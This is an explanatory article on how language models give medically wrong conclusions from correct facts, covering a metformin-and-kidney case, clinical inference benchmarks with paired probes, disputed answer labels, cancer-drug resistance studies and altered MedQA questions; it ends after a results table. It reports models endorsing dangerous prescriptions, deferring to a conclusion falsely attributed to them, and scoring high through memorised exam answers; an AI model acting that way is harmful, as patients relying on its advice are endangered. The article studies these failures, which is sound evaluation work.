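# Correct facts and wrong conclusions in medical advice from language models

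## What counts as a hallucination in medical advice

Patients, students and clinicians now ask medical questions of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers use the term *medical hallucination* when a model presents misleading or false medical content as if it were sound. The term suggests invented content, such as a nonexistent drug or guideline. But an answer can also draw a wrong, sometimes dangerous, conclusion from facts that are all correct, which is harder to notice. Researchers disagree about whether to call this a hallucination, and their counts of hallucinations depend on whether they include such answers.

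A *knowledge error* occurs when the model lacks or misstates a medical fact. A *reasoning error* occurs when the model has access to the needed facts but combines or applies them wrongly. The *knowledge–reasoning gap* is the difference between a model's accuracy on facts and its accuracy on conclusions that depend on those facts.

### Why a fact the model can state may not enter the answer

A language model is a program with billions of numerical settings, called parameters. It computes which word or piece of a word is likely to come next in a text, adds one of the likely candidates, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Developers set the parameters by training the model on huge amounts of text. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* explains to patients and clinicians that the model's abilities rest on the statistical patterns in that text.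 These patterns include medical facts. If someone asks whether severe kidney disease rules out a certain diabetes drug, the wording of the question makes the correct reply likely.

This procedure has no built-in step that lists everything relevant to a patient and checks the draft answer against the list. A fact affects the answer only if the text so far gives it some influence on the next words. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) describes how associations with the immediate wording may dominate the prediction, so that the model gives an answer that fits the prompt but conflicts with a fact it states correctly elsewhere. The paper calls this a *semantic illusion*, after a known effect in people. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two" even though they know the ark was Noah's, because Moses fits the biblical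 scene well enough that they miss the mistake.

### Four errors with different remedies

The most obvious kind of error is a false fact, which anyone can check in a textbook. Agarwal, Jin and colleagues instructed OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write wrong answers to everyday health questions for their collection *MEDHALU*. One example is the claim that pneumonia comes mainly from long exposure to cold. Because the answers were wrong on purpose, the collection illustrates types of error but doesn't show how often they occur.

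A textbook can't show that a model has invented a detail about a patient. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient who reports no family history of disease and a clinical note that records a family history of diabetes. *CuraView* (2026), which describes a system for checking clinical documents, lists similar alterations, such as a daily aspirin dose changed from 81 mg to 325 mg or a blood glucose changed from 96 to 196. Each altered value is medically possible, so the error can be found only by comparing it with the patient's record.

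To find omissions, a reviewer has to start from the patient's record and check what the answer left out. For example, discharge instructions might describe an antibiotic course correctly but not mention the patient's penicillin allergy. Every sentence would be true, but the patient could still be harmed. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) reports a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences from an evaluation of model-written clinical notes. The hallucination rate was 1.47%, and the omission rate was 3.45%.

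A medical answer can state the medicine correctly and match the patient's record but still draw the wrong conclusion, even when the question includes the decisive fact. Checking the facts won't reveal this error, so a reader has to redo the inference.

### A worked example: metformin and failing kidneys

*The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2025) describes a 68-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease. Her eGFR is 25, and she takes 1000 mg of the diabetes drug metformin twice a day. The case comes from a clinical inference benchmark, and a model has to judge the statement that the treatment should improve her blood sugar, reduce her cardiovascular risk and protect her kidneys in the long term.

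Estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) is roughly how many millilitres of fluid the kidneys' filters pass each minute, scaled to a standard body surface of 1.73 square metres. Laboratories calculate it from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, together with details such as age and sex. Healthy young adults usually have values of 90 or more, and a value of 25 means severe impairment.

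That number matters because the kidneys clear metformin from the body, according to *Metformin and Chronic Kidney Disease (CKD)*, a page from NIDDK, the US government's kidney-disease institute. When the kidneys work poorly, the drug can build up and cause lactic acidosis, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes as a serious and potentially deadly condition in which too much lactic acid collects in the blood. US labelling therefore rules out metformin for patients with an eGFR below 30, according to The Medical Letter, a bulletin for prescribers. The labelling advises against starting the drug when eGFR is between 30 and 45, and says doctors should reassess patients already taking it if their eGFR falls below 45.

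From here the correct inference is short. Her eGFR is 25, the limit is 30, and so metformin is the wrong drug for her.

A model can reach a wrong conclusion from correct facts. For example, a patient with diabetes and poor kidney function may be prescribed 1000 mg of metformin twice a day. Metformin treats diabetes, and 1000 mg twice a day is a usual dose, so a model that considers only these two facts will approve the prescription. Both facts are correct, but the dose is meant for adults whose kidneys work. Checking the two facts won't reveal the mistake because neither includes kidney function.

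Jullien and colleagues attribute the failure to models checking drug against disease and drug against dose separately, as if the two results could establish whether this drug, at this dose, is right for this condition. A sound verdict has to consider all three together. The metformin case is in one respect simpler. The labelling rules the drug out at any dose when kidney function is below 30, so the pair of drug and kidney function overrides the others, and the wrong answer leaves it out.

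They tested six models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, and they print two answers to this case. One names the contraindication and the risk of lactic acidosis. The other says that metformin is commonly used to control blood sugar and is not known for protecting the kidneys in the long term. It concludes that the facts neither support nor contradict the statement, and it does not mention the danger. Yet when the researchers asked the model whether the contraindication itself was true or false, it answered "true" and correctly explained the threshold of 30. A *paired probe* is a separate question like this one, which checks whether the model has the fact that the harder question requires.

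The benchmark's required answer, "contradiction", is too strict logically, because metformin might well keep lowering this woman's blood sugar while it endangers her. But a reply that discusses the benefits of this prescription without mentioning her eGFR of 25 is unsafe medical advice, however it is labelled.

The same oversight occurs with other drugs. The literature review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (Heydari and Alavi, 2026) summarises a 2025 experiment in which Li and colleagues gave eight AI systems four clinical pharmacy scenarios. Three quarters of the systems overlooked contraindications. That figure is rough because there were only four scenarios, and it does not show whether the systems lacked the facts or failed to apply them.

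### Where authors draw the line

Whether the metformin answer counts as a hallucination depends on the definition. It easily qualifies under the widest one in common use, which covers "incorrect or misleading medical information" that could harm clinical decisions or patients. *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data* quotes this definition and points out that it includes biased conclusions and reasoning errors as well as factual errors.

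Narrower definitions compare the output with a source text. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of hospital discharge instructions, counts only clinical information that the reference text neither contains nor entails as hallucination, and treats omission as a separate error. *CuraView* looks for sentences that conflict with the patient's record and does not check them against general medical knowledge. By that standard, a summary that copies "metformin 1000 mg twice daily" next to "eGFR 25" from the record contains no hallucination, even if it does not warn about the combination.

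Agarwal and colleagues sort hallucinations by what they conflict with: an established fact, the user's question, or another part of the same answer. This scheme has no category for faulty inference. The approval of metformin contradicts neither an established fact nor another part of the answer. One annotator could label it a conflict with the question because it ignores the kidney value, but another could reasonably not mark it as a hallucination.

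Other taxonomies explicitly include faulty reasoning. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2026) calls hallucination an "umbrella term" and divides it into seven categories: faulty reasoning chains, false or outdated facts, bad citations, neglect or fabrication of the given context, unsafe recommendations, failure to follow instructions, and other errors. The categories mix causes with consequences. A reply that endorses metformin for this woman neglects the context, reasons badly and recommends something unsafe, so how it is counted depends on which of these the annotator or the software detects first.

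The definition of a hallucination can greatly affect the measured rate. Vachhani and colleagues at the company Augnito Research had one model write clinical notes from 100 consultation transcripts and a second model judge them. When they told the judge to flag every claim that the transcript did not explicitly state, the mean hallucination rate was 35.2%. It fell to 9.1% when they told the judge to accept inferences that a trained clinician would draw, close to the 10.4% found by human annotators. Much of the difference came from sound clinical inferences. For example, when a patient describes burning stomach pain after meals and six months of daily ibuprofen, a competent note includes peptic ulcer disease as a likely diagnosis, even if the doctor never mentions it.

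Besides a different definition, the second judge had a database of clinical terms and an instruction to call something a hallucination only as a last resort, which by itself lowers the rate. Even so, the experiment shows a problem with using either definition to assess reasoning. The strict definition counts correct inferences as hallucinations along with wrong ones. Under the lenient one, wrong conclusions can pass if they look medically reasonable, such as approving the usual dose of a common drug for a patient whose kidney function makes that dose unsafe.

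Heydari and Alavi conclude that the field has no agreed operational definition of hallucination, and that this makes it hard to compare studies, estimate how common hallucinations are or tell whether a remedy works. Only five of the 21 sources in their review are empirical, so the review itself has little measurement to draw on.

### Telling a knowledge error from a reasoning error

A wrong conclusion can come from a false fact or from faulty reasoning, and the conclusion alone does not show which. Metformin labelling used creatinine alone to measure kidney function until the FDA required manufacturers to switch to eGFR. A model that reproduces the older rule, or puts the eGFR limit at 20, could reason correctly from that false premise and approve the woman's prescription. She would be in the same danger as if the model had stated the right limit and drawn the wrong conclusion from it, but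 the error would need a different fix. An up-to-date reference text can correct a wrong threshold, but it is of little help to a model that already states the right one.

Some taxonomies label factual errors and reasoning errors separately. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) distinguishes a "medical knowledge error", the presentation of incorrect medical facts, from a "clinical reasoning error", an invalid inference from evidence that the model has otherwise identified correctly. But *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey of medical AI agents, defines "reasoning hallucination" as a chain of reasoning that is logically coherent but factually unsound, which is nearly the opposite of a clinical reasoning error. The survey describes such chains as especially dangerous because their fluency makes readers less suspicious. The same warning applies to fluent but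 invalid arguments from true premises.

The labels also overlap in practice. In *Cohort Discovery*, Ghosh, Schneider and colleagues (2025) reviewed research that uses language models to match patients with clinical trials. They found "lack of knowledge" and "incorrect reasoning" listed as independent error types, although the one often leads to the other. They also found that the label "incorrect knowledge" commonly covers both cases where the model recalls a fact wrongly and cases where it recalls the fact correctly but fails to apply the patient details in the prompt. Someone reading a table of error counts could mistake the second kind of error for a lack of knowledge.

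Many real errors are borderline hallucinations. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) profiles 59 expert-confirmed hallucinations in answers about European heart guidelines. Shifted numerical thresholds made up 42.4% of them, changes to the strength or logic of a recommendation 23.7%, and fabricated attributions only 10.2%. A shifted threshold is formally a false fact, but it is close to the correct value, unlike the invented drug that the word "hallucination" suggests.

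Kim and colleagues propose sorting errors by experiment rather than by reading them. The tester asks the same question in about ten wordings that add no hints, and may also vary the instructions and the settings that control how the model picks its words. If the model answers any version correctly, the knowledge was accessible and the error is a *semantic illusion*. If it answers none correctly and never expresses doubt, the error is a *confabulation*, which probably means that the knowledge is missing or out of reach. More rewordings can only move errors out of the confabulation group, so the size of that group is an upper limit on the knowledge the model cannot access. In their trials, methods for correcting hallucinations worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations.

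When advice depends on several facts, this test can't show whether a model has a fact but fails to apply it. A model might endorse the metformin prescription under all ten wordings and still confirm, when asked directly, that an eGFR below 30 rules the drug out. The direct question goes beyond rewording because it supplies the link between kidney function and the drug that the model failed to make. Rewording alone would class the error as a confabulation and suggest that the model lacked the fact, while adding the direct question as a paired probe would show that the model had it.

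### Exam scores and the question of reasoning

Most tests of medical models have used examination questions. A typical question begins with a *vignette*, a short written patient case, and ends with several possible answers. The best-known collection, MedQA, follows the style of the US Medical Licensing Examination, which doctors must pass to practise in the United States. Pan and colleagues put the passing mark at 60%. The sixteen models they tested, including o3, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, had a median score of 86% on the unaltered questions, and the best systems have scored above 90%. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated because scores are so close to the maximum that it hardly separates one strong model from another.

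Two techniques helped raise scores on multi-step questions. In a *chain of thought*, the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Each new word depends on the text so far, so writing "eGFR 25, limit 30" lets the comparison directly influence the answer. A *reasoning model* is trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. Neither technique guarantees a sound result. Kim and colleagues note that models often build on an early mistake in such a chain instead of correcting it.

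Models' reasoning became a pressing question once they earned near-perfect scores on the medical licensing examination. When models failed the examination, missing knowledge could explain most of their errors. A model that answers more than nine in ten questions correctly has most of the facts that everyday advice requires, so when it misses a textbook contraindication, the cause may well be something other than missing knowledge.

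High MedQA scores may overstate a model's clinical ability. MedQA is public, so a model may have seen its questions or answers in training, a problem known as *contamination*. Pan and colleagues add that developers tune their systems to famous benchmarks, and the scores may then reflect superficial memorisation. The format also helps the model, because the correct answer is always among the options and the vignette supplies the findings that the examiner thought relevant. The questions people ask in ordinary life, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, are often vague or incomplete. For example, a woman who asks a chatbot whether her metformin dose is normal may not mention her eGFR. A high MedQA score can therefore result from sound clinical inference, memory of the questions, or both, and the total score is not enough to determine which.

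## Tests that check the fact and the inference separately

An exam score doesn't show whether a wrong answer came from a missing fact or a faulty inference, but paired probes that test the fact separately can help. Jullien and colleagues designed their clinical inference benchmark, the source of the metformin case, around such probes. In August 2025 they reported that six models judged the probes correctly about 92% of the time but gave the required conclusion only about 25% of the time. They attributed the difference to a failure of reasoning, but that interpretation depends on the required conclusions being correct, which is doubtful for some items.

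### How the benchmark works

The benchmark uses *natural language inference*, the task of deciding how a statement relates to a text, called the premise. The model labels each statement as *entailment*, *contradiction* or *neutral*. Jullien and colleagues define these labels by considering every clinically plausible situation in which the premise holds. The label is entailment if the statement is true in all of those situations, contradiction if it is true in none of them, and neutral otherwise. A premise that merely gives no reason to believe a statement therefore does not contradict it.

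The researchers wrote templates for four families of inference and filled them in to make ten items per family, 40 in all. Each item has two true-or-false probes. One states the relevant medical knowledge and applies it correctly, and the other is a false statement that serves as a control. In the metformin item, the control is that the dose is acceptable in severe kidney impairment and does not raise the risk of lactic acidosis. Because of the controls, a model that answered "true" to everything would score only 50%.

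The six models ranged from o3 to a small, 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2. Each model answered every item 20 times, ten with a direct prompt that asked for the label and ten with a chain-of-thought prompt that also asked for step-by-step reasoning. There were 4,800 answers to the main questions, but they covered only 40 items.

### The four families of inference

*Causal attribution* items test whether a model can tell an observed result from an effect of treatment. The premise reports what happened to patients after they took a drug, either a measured outcome or a list of side effects, and the statement claims that the drug worked. There is no untreated group. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which the researchers adopt, the causal effect of a treatment T on an outcome Y is

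E[Y | do(T = 1)] − E[Y | do(T = 0)]

E means the average, and "do" means that someone assigns the treatment instead of observing who received it. The formula takes the average outcome if everyone had the drug and subtracts the average outcome if nobody did. A report on treated patients alone leaves the second average unknown. According to Jullien and colleagues, models often skip the subtraction and treat the presence of a number, such as the share of patients who responded, as proof that the drug works.

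The metformin case belongs to a family called *compositional grounding*. The premise gives a patient, a diagnosis, a drug, a dose and a schedule, and the statement is that the patient will get the benefits the drug has at its standard dose. The combination is harmful, although parts of it look normal. In *Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI*, a follow-up to the benchmark, Jullien, Xu and colleagues (2025) discuss an elderly patient with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia who receives 120 mg of fludarabine per square metre of body surface daily for 14 days. The standard course is 25 mg per square metre daily for five days, so this patient would get more than thirteen times the usual total. DeepSeek R1 concluded that the treatment would probably work because doctors use fludarabine for this leukaemia. It had matched the drug to the disease and ignored the dose. The researchers find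 this checking of pairs throughout the family, including in the metformin case.

In *epistemic verification* items, a clinician makes a diagnosis that the findings do not support. One premise describes a 25-year-old woman with fever, pain in her side and painful urination, whose urine culture has grown the bacterium *E. coli*. Her physician attributes the pain to a pulled muscle. The statement to be judged is that she has a urinary tract infection, and the required label is "entailment". Formally, the researchers treat each sentence of a premise as somebody's report, with its own degree of credibility, and reject the less credible of two reports that can't both be true. For example, a record that gives a weight of 150 kg and a body mass index of 17 must contain an error, since the patient would have to be almost three metres tall. Models tend to defer to the clinician's opinion. In one answer,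 the model described the infection as reasonable on the objective evidence but still chose "contradiction" because the physician disagreed.

The last family, *risk state abstraction*, defines risk as the probability of each bad event multiplied by its harm, summed over all possible events. In one premise, 20 of 70 trial patients had pain at the injection site and 3 had a heart attack, and the statement is that injection-site pain carried the highest patient risk. The pain was about seven times as common, so heart attacks carried more risk if one is more than about seven times as harmful. Some answers ranked the events by frequency alone. Other items describe symptoms that could have a dangerous cause. In one, a 40-year-old woman has a mild fever and pain near one kidney, and the statement is that pneumonia is ruled out. One model wrote that pneumonia seemed unlikely and concluded that the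 statement followed.

### Scores by family and model

The table gives the percentage of required labels that each model produced, first under the direct prompt and then with a chain of thought. The last two rows show the average for each family over all models and both prompts.

| Model | Causal attribution | Compositional grounding | Epistemic verification | Risk state abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
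| DeepSeek R1 | 31 / 50 | 14 / 19 | 32 / 31 | 16 / 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77 / 73 | 2 / 1 | 28 / 29 | 7 / 11 |
| o3 | 73 / 72 | 0 / 0 | 18 / 17 | 0 / 0 |
| GPT-4o | 32 / 24 | 2 / 2 | 23 / 29 | 3 / 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22 / 64 | 0 / 0 | 15 / 8 | 5 / 1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7 / 29 | 5 / 10 | 33 / 27 | 25 / 27 |
| Mean, main questions | 46 | 5 | 24 | 9 |
| Mean, probes | 93 | 96 | 93 | 86 |

Jullien and colleagues report a mean of 91.8% on the probes and 25% on the main questions. Their detailed scores match the probe figure, but the 48 main-question scores average 21%. Their appendix is closer to this lower figure, with averages of 22.6% with a chain of thought and 19.6% without. The detailed scores also give slightly different family averages, 49% for causal attribution and 4% for compositional grounding. These differences don't change the overall pattern. Llama accounts for much of the error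 on the probes, and the other five models average 96%.

The wrong answers were also repeatable. On average, 87% of a model's ten answers to an item agreed with its most common label for that item, compared with about 50% for random picking among the three labels. The researchers infer that the models were applying fixed shortcuts rather than guessing. Step-by-step reasoning helped by only three percentage points on average, and from reading the written steps, the researchers suspect that many of them justified an answer the model had already chosen.

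### How much patchy recall could explain

A model with small gaps in its knowledge will fail more often on questions that need several facts. Suppose a conclusion requires three facts, and the model has each with a probability of 91.8%, the average probe score. If the gaps are independent, it has all three with a probability of 0.918³, or about 77%. If they aren't independent, the probability is still at least 75.4%, because each fact is missing 8.2% of the time and the chance that any of the three is missing is at most 3 × 8.2%, or 24.6%.

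True-or-false questions overstate what a model knows, because a guess is right half the time. If a model guessed at random whenever it didn't know a fact, a score of 91.8% would correspond to knowing 83.6% of the facts. It would then know all three facts in 58% of cases, which is still more than twice the reported 25%. Without the correction for guessing, independent gaps in knowledge would produce a score of 25% only if a typical item depended on about sixteen facts, and the metformin item depends on only a few.

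The calculation rules out one explanation, that the models had never learned enough of the medicine. But it assumes that a model which recognises a fact will also recall it when needed. In the probe, the model only has to judge a fact it is shown, while the main question doesn't mention that fact. To get the metformin item right, a model has to recall the kidney threshold unprompted. If it recalled each of three facts only 63% of the time, it would have all three in 25% of cases, and failures of recall could account for the whole score. Open questions, such as when a doctor should avoid metformin, would measure unprompted recall, but the benchmark has none.

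The probes also include part of the reasoning. The true probe for the metformin item goes beyond the threshold and states that this patient's dosage is contraindicated because of severe kidney impairment, so a model that answers "true" has accepted the inference as well as the fact. The researchers intended this, since they wanted to know whether models can recognise a correct application of knowledge. The high probe scores are therefore evidence of some reasoning ability, which the models failed to use when the question was less direct.

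### The wound-healing item

Silver sulfadiazine is an antibacterial cream for burns and other wounds. In one causal item, 8 of 20 wounds treated with it had healed over completely by day 14, and the statement is that the cream accelerates wound healing within two weeks. The premise does not mention untreated wounds. If 4 of the 20 would have healed without the cream, it raised the healing rate from 20% to 40%. If 8 would have healed anyway, it made no difference, and if 12 would have, it slowed healing. The premise is consistent with all three cases, but the statement is true only in the first, so the right label by the paper's definition is "neutral".

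The template for causal items, however, gives the label as "contradiction". That would be correct only if healing in 8 of 20 wounds showed that the cream does not speed up healing. In their discussion of this item, Jullien and colleagues call "neutral" the correct label and praise an answer that gave this label because there was no control group. The follow-up study also labels the item "neutral". The answer key can't match both the template and the discussion, and the published causal scores could have been calculated with either label.

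If the answer key follows the template, the test overstates the gap between knowledge and reasoning. Suppose a model answers "neutral" to the main question and "true" to the probe, which states that the result doesn't prove the cream effective because there is no comparison group. Both answers are sound and consistent with each other, but under the template's label the researchers would count the first as a failure of reasoning and the second as proof that the model had the necessary knowledge.

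Relabelling would not fix every answer. One model chose "entailment" on the grounds that 40% healing "supports the claim of accelerated healing", which is wrong under any convention. Others chose "neutral" because they treated 40% as too few to matter, without considering what would have happened to untreated wounds. Those answers would be correct under a corrected key, despite their poor reasoning.

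### Why the models scored below chance

A model that picked labels at random would score about 33%. The models averaged 5% on compositional items and 9% on risk items, so their errors were systematic. They may have relied on bad shortcuts, or they may have applied the labels by different criteria from the researchers. The 87% consistency fits both explanations, because a model that uses "neutral" differently from the researchers will also give the same wrong answer every time.

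This disagreement lowers models' scores because the templates offer "neutral" as an option, but none of the four has it as the required label. A model that always answered "neutral" would therefore score zero. Always answering "contradiction" would get every causal and compositional item right and score at least 50% on the benchmark, while the best of the six models averaged 28.5%.

The prompt for the main questions also encourages "neutral". It tells the model to give the relationship between statement and premise, but doesn't define the labels or mention medical knowledge. Labels in natural language inference usually depend on what the text supports, so a careful reader could argue that a record of a prescription does not settle what the patient should expect, and choose "neutral" even for a dangerous prescription. The probe prompt tells the model to use "established medical knowledge".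 The two questions differ in their instructions and number of possible answers, as well as in whether they test knowledge or inference.

This makes the results on risk easier to understand. Llama, with its 3 billion parameters, scored 25% and 27% under the two prompts, while o3 got none of its 200 answers right. Yet on the probes for the same items, o3 scored 90% and 86%, against Llama's 81% and 66%. Jullien and colleagues conclude that a model's size is a poor guide to its reasoning. That may be so, but Llama's scores are also not far from the 33% expected from random answers. If o3 regularly chose "neutral" when a premise left room for doubt, it would score lower than a model that answered at random. The published accuracy figures don't show which wrong labels the models chose, and a count of them would largely settle the question.

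Some of the required labels are open to dispute on medical or linguistic grounds. In statistics, "risk" often means how frequently an event occurs, and in that sense injection-site pain did carry the highest risk. The standard of doubt also differs between families. In the pneumonia item, a model must not treat an unlikely disease as ruled out. But the follow-up study includes a man with chest discomfort after meals and a normal endoscopy, whose physician diagnoses a heart attack without an electrocardiogram or a blood test for heart damage. The required label for "The patient has myocardial infarction" is "contradiction", although nobody has ruled out a heart attack by the standard of the pneumonia item.

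The number of items limits what anyone can conclude about a particular family. Ten answers to one item are not ten independent tests. If a model gets three of ten items right, a 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on items of that kind runs from about 7% to 65%. Jullien and colleagues acknowledge this, calling their conclusions "indicative rather than definitive", and concede that strict labels may hide partly successful reasoning.

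Evidence still supports their interpretation. The printed answers include confident endorsements of claims that do not follow, such as the approval of the fludarabine overdose in the follow-up, and these are wrong however "neutral" is read. The models that wrote them had mostly passed probes on the same kind of medicine. The benchmark doesn't establish how common such errors are, because its scores combine them with defensible answers that carried the wrong label.

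### A larger set of items and newer models

In the follow-up, revised in January 2026, Jullien and colleagues expanded the benchmark to 200 items and tested GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o-mini. The average score with ordinary prompts was again about 23%. GPT-5.1, the newest of the four, scored 0% on compositional items under the direct prompt and 0.4% with a chain of thought. So the low scores were not specific to the first 40 items, and they persisted in a newer model. But the same group made the new items by the same method, so any fault in the labels would carry over. The follow-up also tested only the main questions, so there are no probe scores for GPT-5.1.

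The risk scores in this larger set vary so much between models that they are hard to interpret as a measure of medical judgement. Under the direct prompt, GPT-4.1 scored 90.2%, GPT-5.1 49.1% and DeepSeek R1 10.9%. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.1 fell to 24.7%. Scores for a single model also changed with the choice of items. Under the direct prompt, DeepSeek R1 got 16% right on the original ten risk items, 39% on the twenty in an earlier version of the follow-up, and 11% on the fifty in the later version. Different releases of the model may have contributed to these changes, but their size is a reason not to rank models by such results.

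The follow-up offers some support for the labels. Three volunteers (an expert in language inference, a doctor and a physician associate) independently labelled 50 items. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.92, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so people can evidently learn to apply the labels. However, the volunteers received a definition of the task with each item, and the models under ordinary prompts did not, so comparing the two is unfair. High agreement also doesn't show that the definition the volunteers shared is sound.

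Giving the models the rules too makes the comparison fairer, and the structured prompts in the follow-up do this. These prompts raised GPT-4.1's score on compositional items from 3.5% to 59.5% but left GPT-5.1's at 0.4%. Unfamiliarity with the labelling rules may therefore explain much of GPT-4.1's failure, but it doesn't obviously explain GPT-5.1's.

### Cancer drugs and resistance mutations

In *From Mutation to Medication*, an independent group (Ashrafi and Daneshjou, 2026) used paired probes without relying on the three inference labels. They studied cancers with a mutation that makes a particular drug ineffective. For example, leukaemia cells with the T315I mutation in the gene *ABL1* do not respond to the drug imatinib. The researchers took 312 such cases from CIViC, a public database of expert-recorded evidence on cancer mutations. They gave the model the cancer, the mutation and the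 proposed drug, and asked for one of four verdicts, from "strongly recommend" to "do not recommend". In a separate call, they asked whether the mutation was associated with resistance to the drug.

The seven models that took both tests affirmed the resistance in 63.5% to 88.5% of cases, but differed far more in whether they used that fact when judging the drug. Claude Opus 5 endorsed the drug in 9.9% of the cases where it had affirmed the resistance and in 58.9% of those where it had said it did not know, counting the verdict "consider" as an endorsement. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the figures were 9.1% and 32.8%. One would expect this pattern from a model that uses the fact in its advice. GPT-4o showed the reverse pattern, endorsing the drug more often after affirming the resistance (60.5%) than after saying it did not know (35.4%). The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which affirmed the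 resistance and endorsed the drug anyway in roughly 69% of all cases.

These numbers could reflect a knowledge–reasoning gap that puts patients at risk, but a model that tends to say yes would produce much the same ones. It would agree both that the mutation causes resistance and that the drug is worth considering. The knowledge question can't expose this habit because, unlike the true-and-false pairs of Jullien and colleagues, it covered only cases in which "yes" was the right answer. The treatment question can, because Ashrafi and Daneshjou also asked it about 418 cases in which the mutation makes the tumour sensitive to the drug. The open model Qwen 2.5 7B endorsed 81.4% of the drugs that would fail and 82.3% of those with evidence in their favour, so its answers apparently had little to do with the mutation.

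To allow for this, the researchers compared endorsement rates for sensitive and resistant cases with the same gene and strength of evidence. The difference was 39.7 percentage points for Claude Opus 5, 16.7 for GPT-4o and 5.3 for GPT-4o-mini, the last too small to distinguish from zero. They devised this measure after seeing weak results from their preregistered analysis, and they describe it as exploratory.

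Another experiment by Ashrafi and Daneshjou shows why it is risky to infer hidden knowledge from a probe. Before asking for a recommendation, they quoted each model's earlier answer about resistance back to it. GPT-4o's endorsement of the resisted drugs fell from 54.2% to 6.7%. Then, for cases in which the model had affirmed the resistance, they told it that it had concluded the opposite, and GPT-4o endorsed the drug 95.2% of the time. It followed the conclusion the prompt attributed to it, whether or not that conclusion was its own, so the earlier drop does not show that it had only needed a reminder. Claude Opus 5 was much harder to mislead, and endorsed 17.6% of the drugs after the false attribution. A bare instruction to reflect the evidence for the specific mutation changed endorsement by less than one percentage point on average across the seven models. Ashrafi and Daneshjou therefore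 treat the mismatch between statements and recommendations as a fact about the models' outputs, and do not claim that the models held knowledge they failed to apply.

The measured failure rate here also depends on which database supplies the correct answers. A second database, OncoKB, has assessments for 175 of the 312 resistance cases and confirms the resistance in only 41. In those 41 cases, four models from three companies endorsed the drug at most 2.4% of the time. Many of the apparent errors therefore involve mutations for which the evidence is thin or the expert databases disagree. However, Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly recommended the drug in 39% of the 41 confirmed cases. No clinicians answered the same questions, so there is no human error rate for comparison.

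The study shows progress more clearly than the inference benchmark does. GPT-5 separated sensitive from resistant cases by 38.9 points, level with Claude Opus 5 and well ahead of the GPT-4 models. But in 11.9% of cases it gave an unqualified strong recommendation for a drug that the mutation makes ineffective. It did this twice as often as GPT-4o, which more often hedged with "consider". When the prompt included the database's evidence of resistance, GPT-5 still endorsed 15.1% of the drugs. Missing knowledge can't explain those endorsements, although some may be defensible where the evidence is weak.

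### Tests that avoid the dispute over labels

Tests of more recent models also find high scores on medical knowledge and low scores on decisions. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) covers ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, all of which scored near the maximum on questions about guidelines. On realistic cases, the mean score was 0.770 out of 1 for identifying the relevant clinical information, 0.366 for applying evidence and 0.160 for the final recommendation. GPT-5.6-sol scored highest on recommendations, at 0.246. But the guideline questions were not paired with the cases. A model may fail on a recommendation because it requires a rarer fact than the guideline questions did, or because the marking is stricter.

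The type of inference also matters, and 40 or even 200 items from a few templates can't cover the range found in clinical trial reports. In *Assessing the Difficulty of Inference Types in Natural Language Inference*, Aguiar, Zweigenbaum and Naderi added 1,949 annotations to an older collection of inference questions about trials, marking which of 17 types of inference each question involves. They used the annotations to test open models such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Such annotations can show where models have trouble, but distinguishing a difficult inference from a missing fact would still require a probe for each question.

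Another approach is to change a detail about the patient and see whether the advice changes. *Do Clinical Models Change Treatment Decisions?* (2026) introduces ClinPivot, a test of whether a model revises its choice of treatment when a patient-specific constraint rules some options out. In the metformin case, such a test would describe the same woman once with healthy kidneys and once with an eGFR of 25. A model that recommends metformin both times has failed to use the kidney value, and a grader can see this without arguing over the meaning of "neutral".

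## Exam questions altered so that a memorised answer fails

A test can also keep the patient the same and change the answer options. A model that saw a MedQA question in training may associate it with the correct option, "Reassurance", and pick that option without using the vignette. If researchers replace "Reassurance" with "None of the other answers", the association no longer helps. A model that reasons from the vignette should find that none of the remaining options matches its conclusion and choose the new one, so its score should stay the same. A drop would suggest that the model had relied on a familiar answer.

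This argument relies on the assumptions that the altered question is no harder for someone who reasons through it, and that the model is not biased against the new option. Evidence from students and from models casts doubt on both.

### The "None of the other answers" experiment

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made this substitution in 100 MedQA questions. A clinician checked the altered questions and confirmed that "None of the other answers" was now correct in 68 of them. In March and April 2025, six models answered the original and altered versions of those 68 questions, using chain-of-thought prompts. Two of the six, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, are reasoning models.

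| Model | Original questions (%) | Altered questions (%) | Drop (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.65 | 83.82 | 8.82 |
| o3-mini | 95.59 | 79.41 | 16.18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.24 | 61.76 | 26.47 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.65 | 58.82 | 33.82 |
| GPT-4o | 85.29 | 48.53 | 36.76 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.88 | 42.65 | 38.24 |

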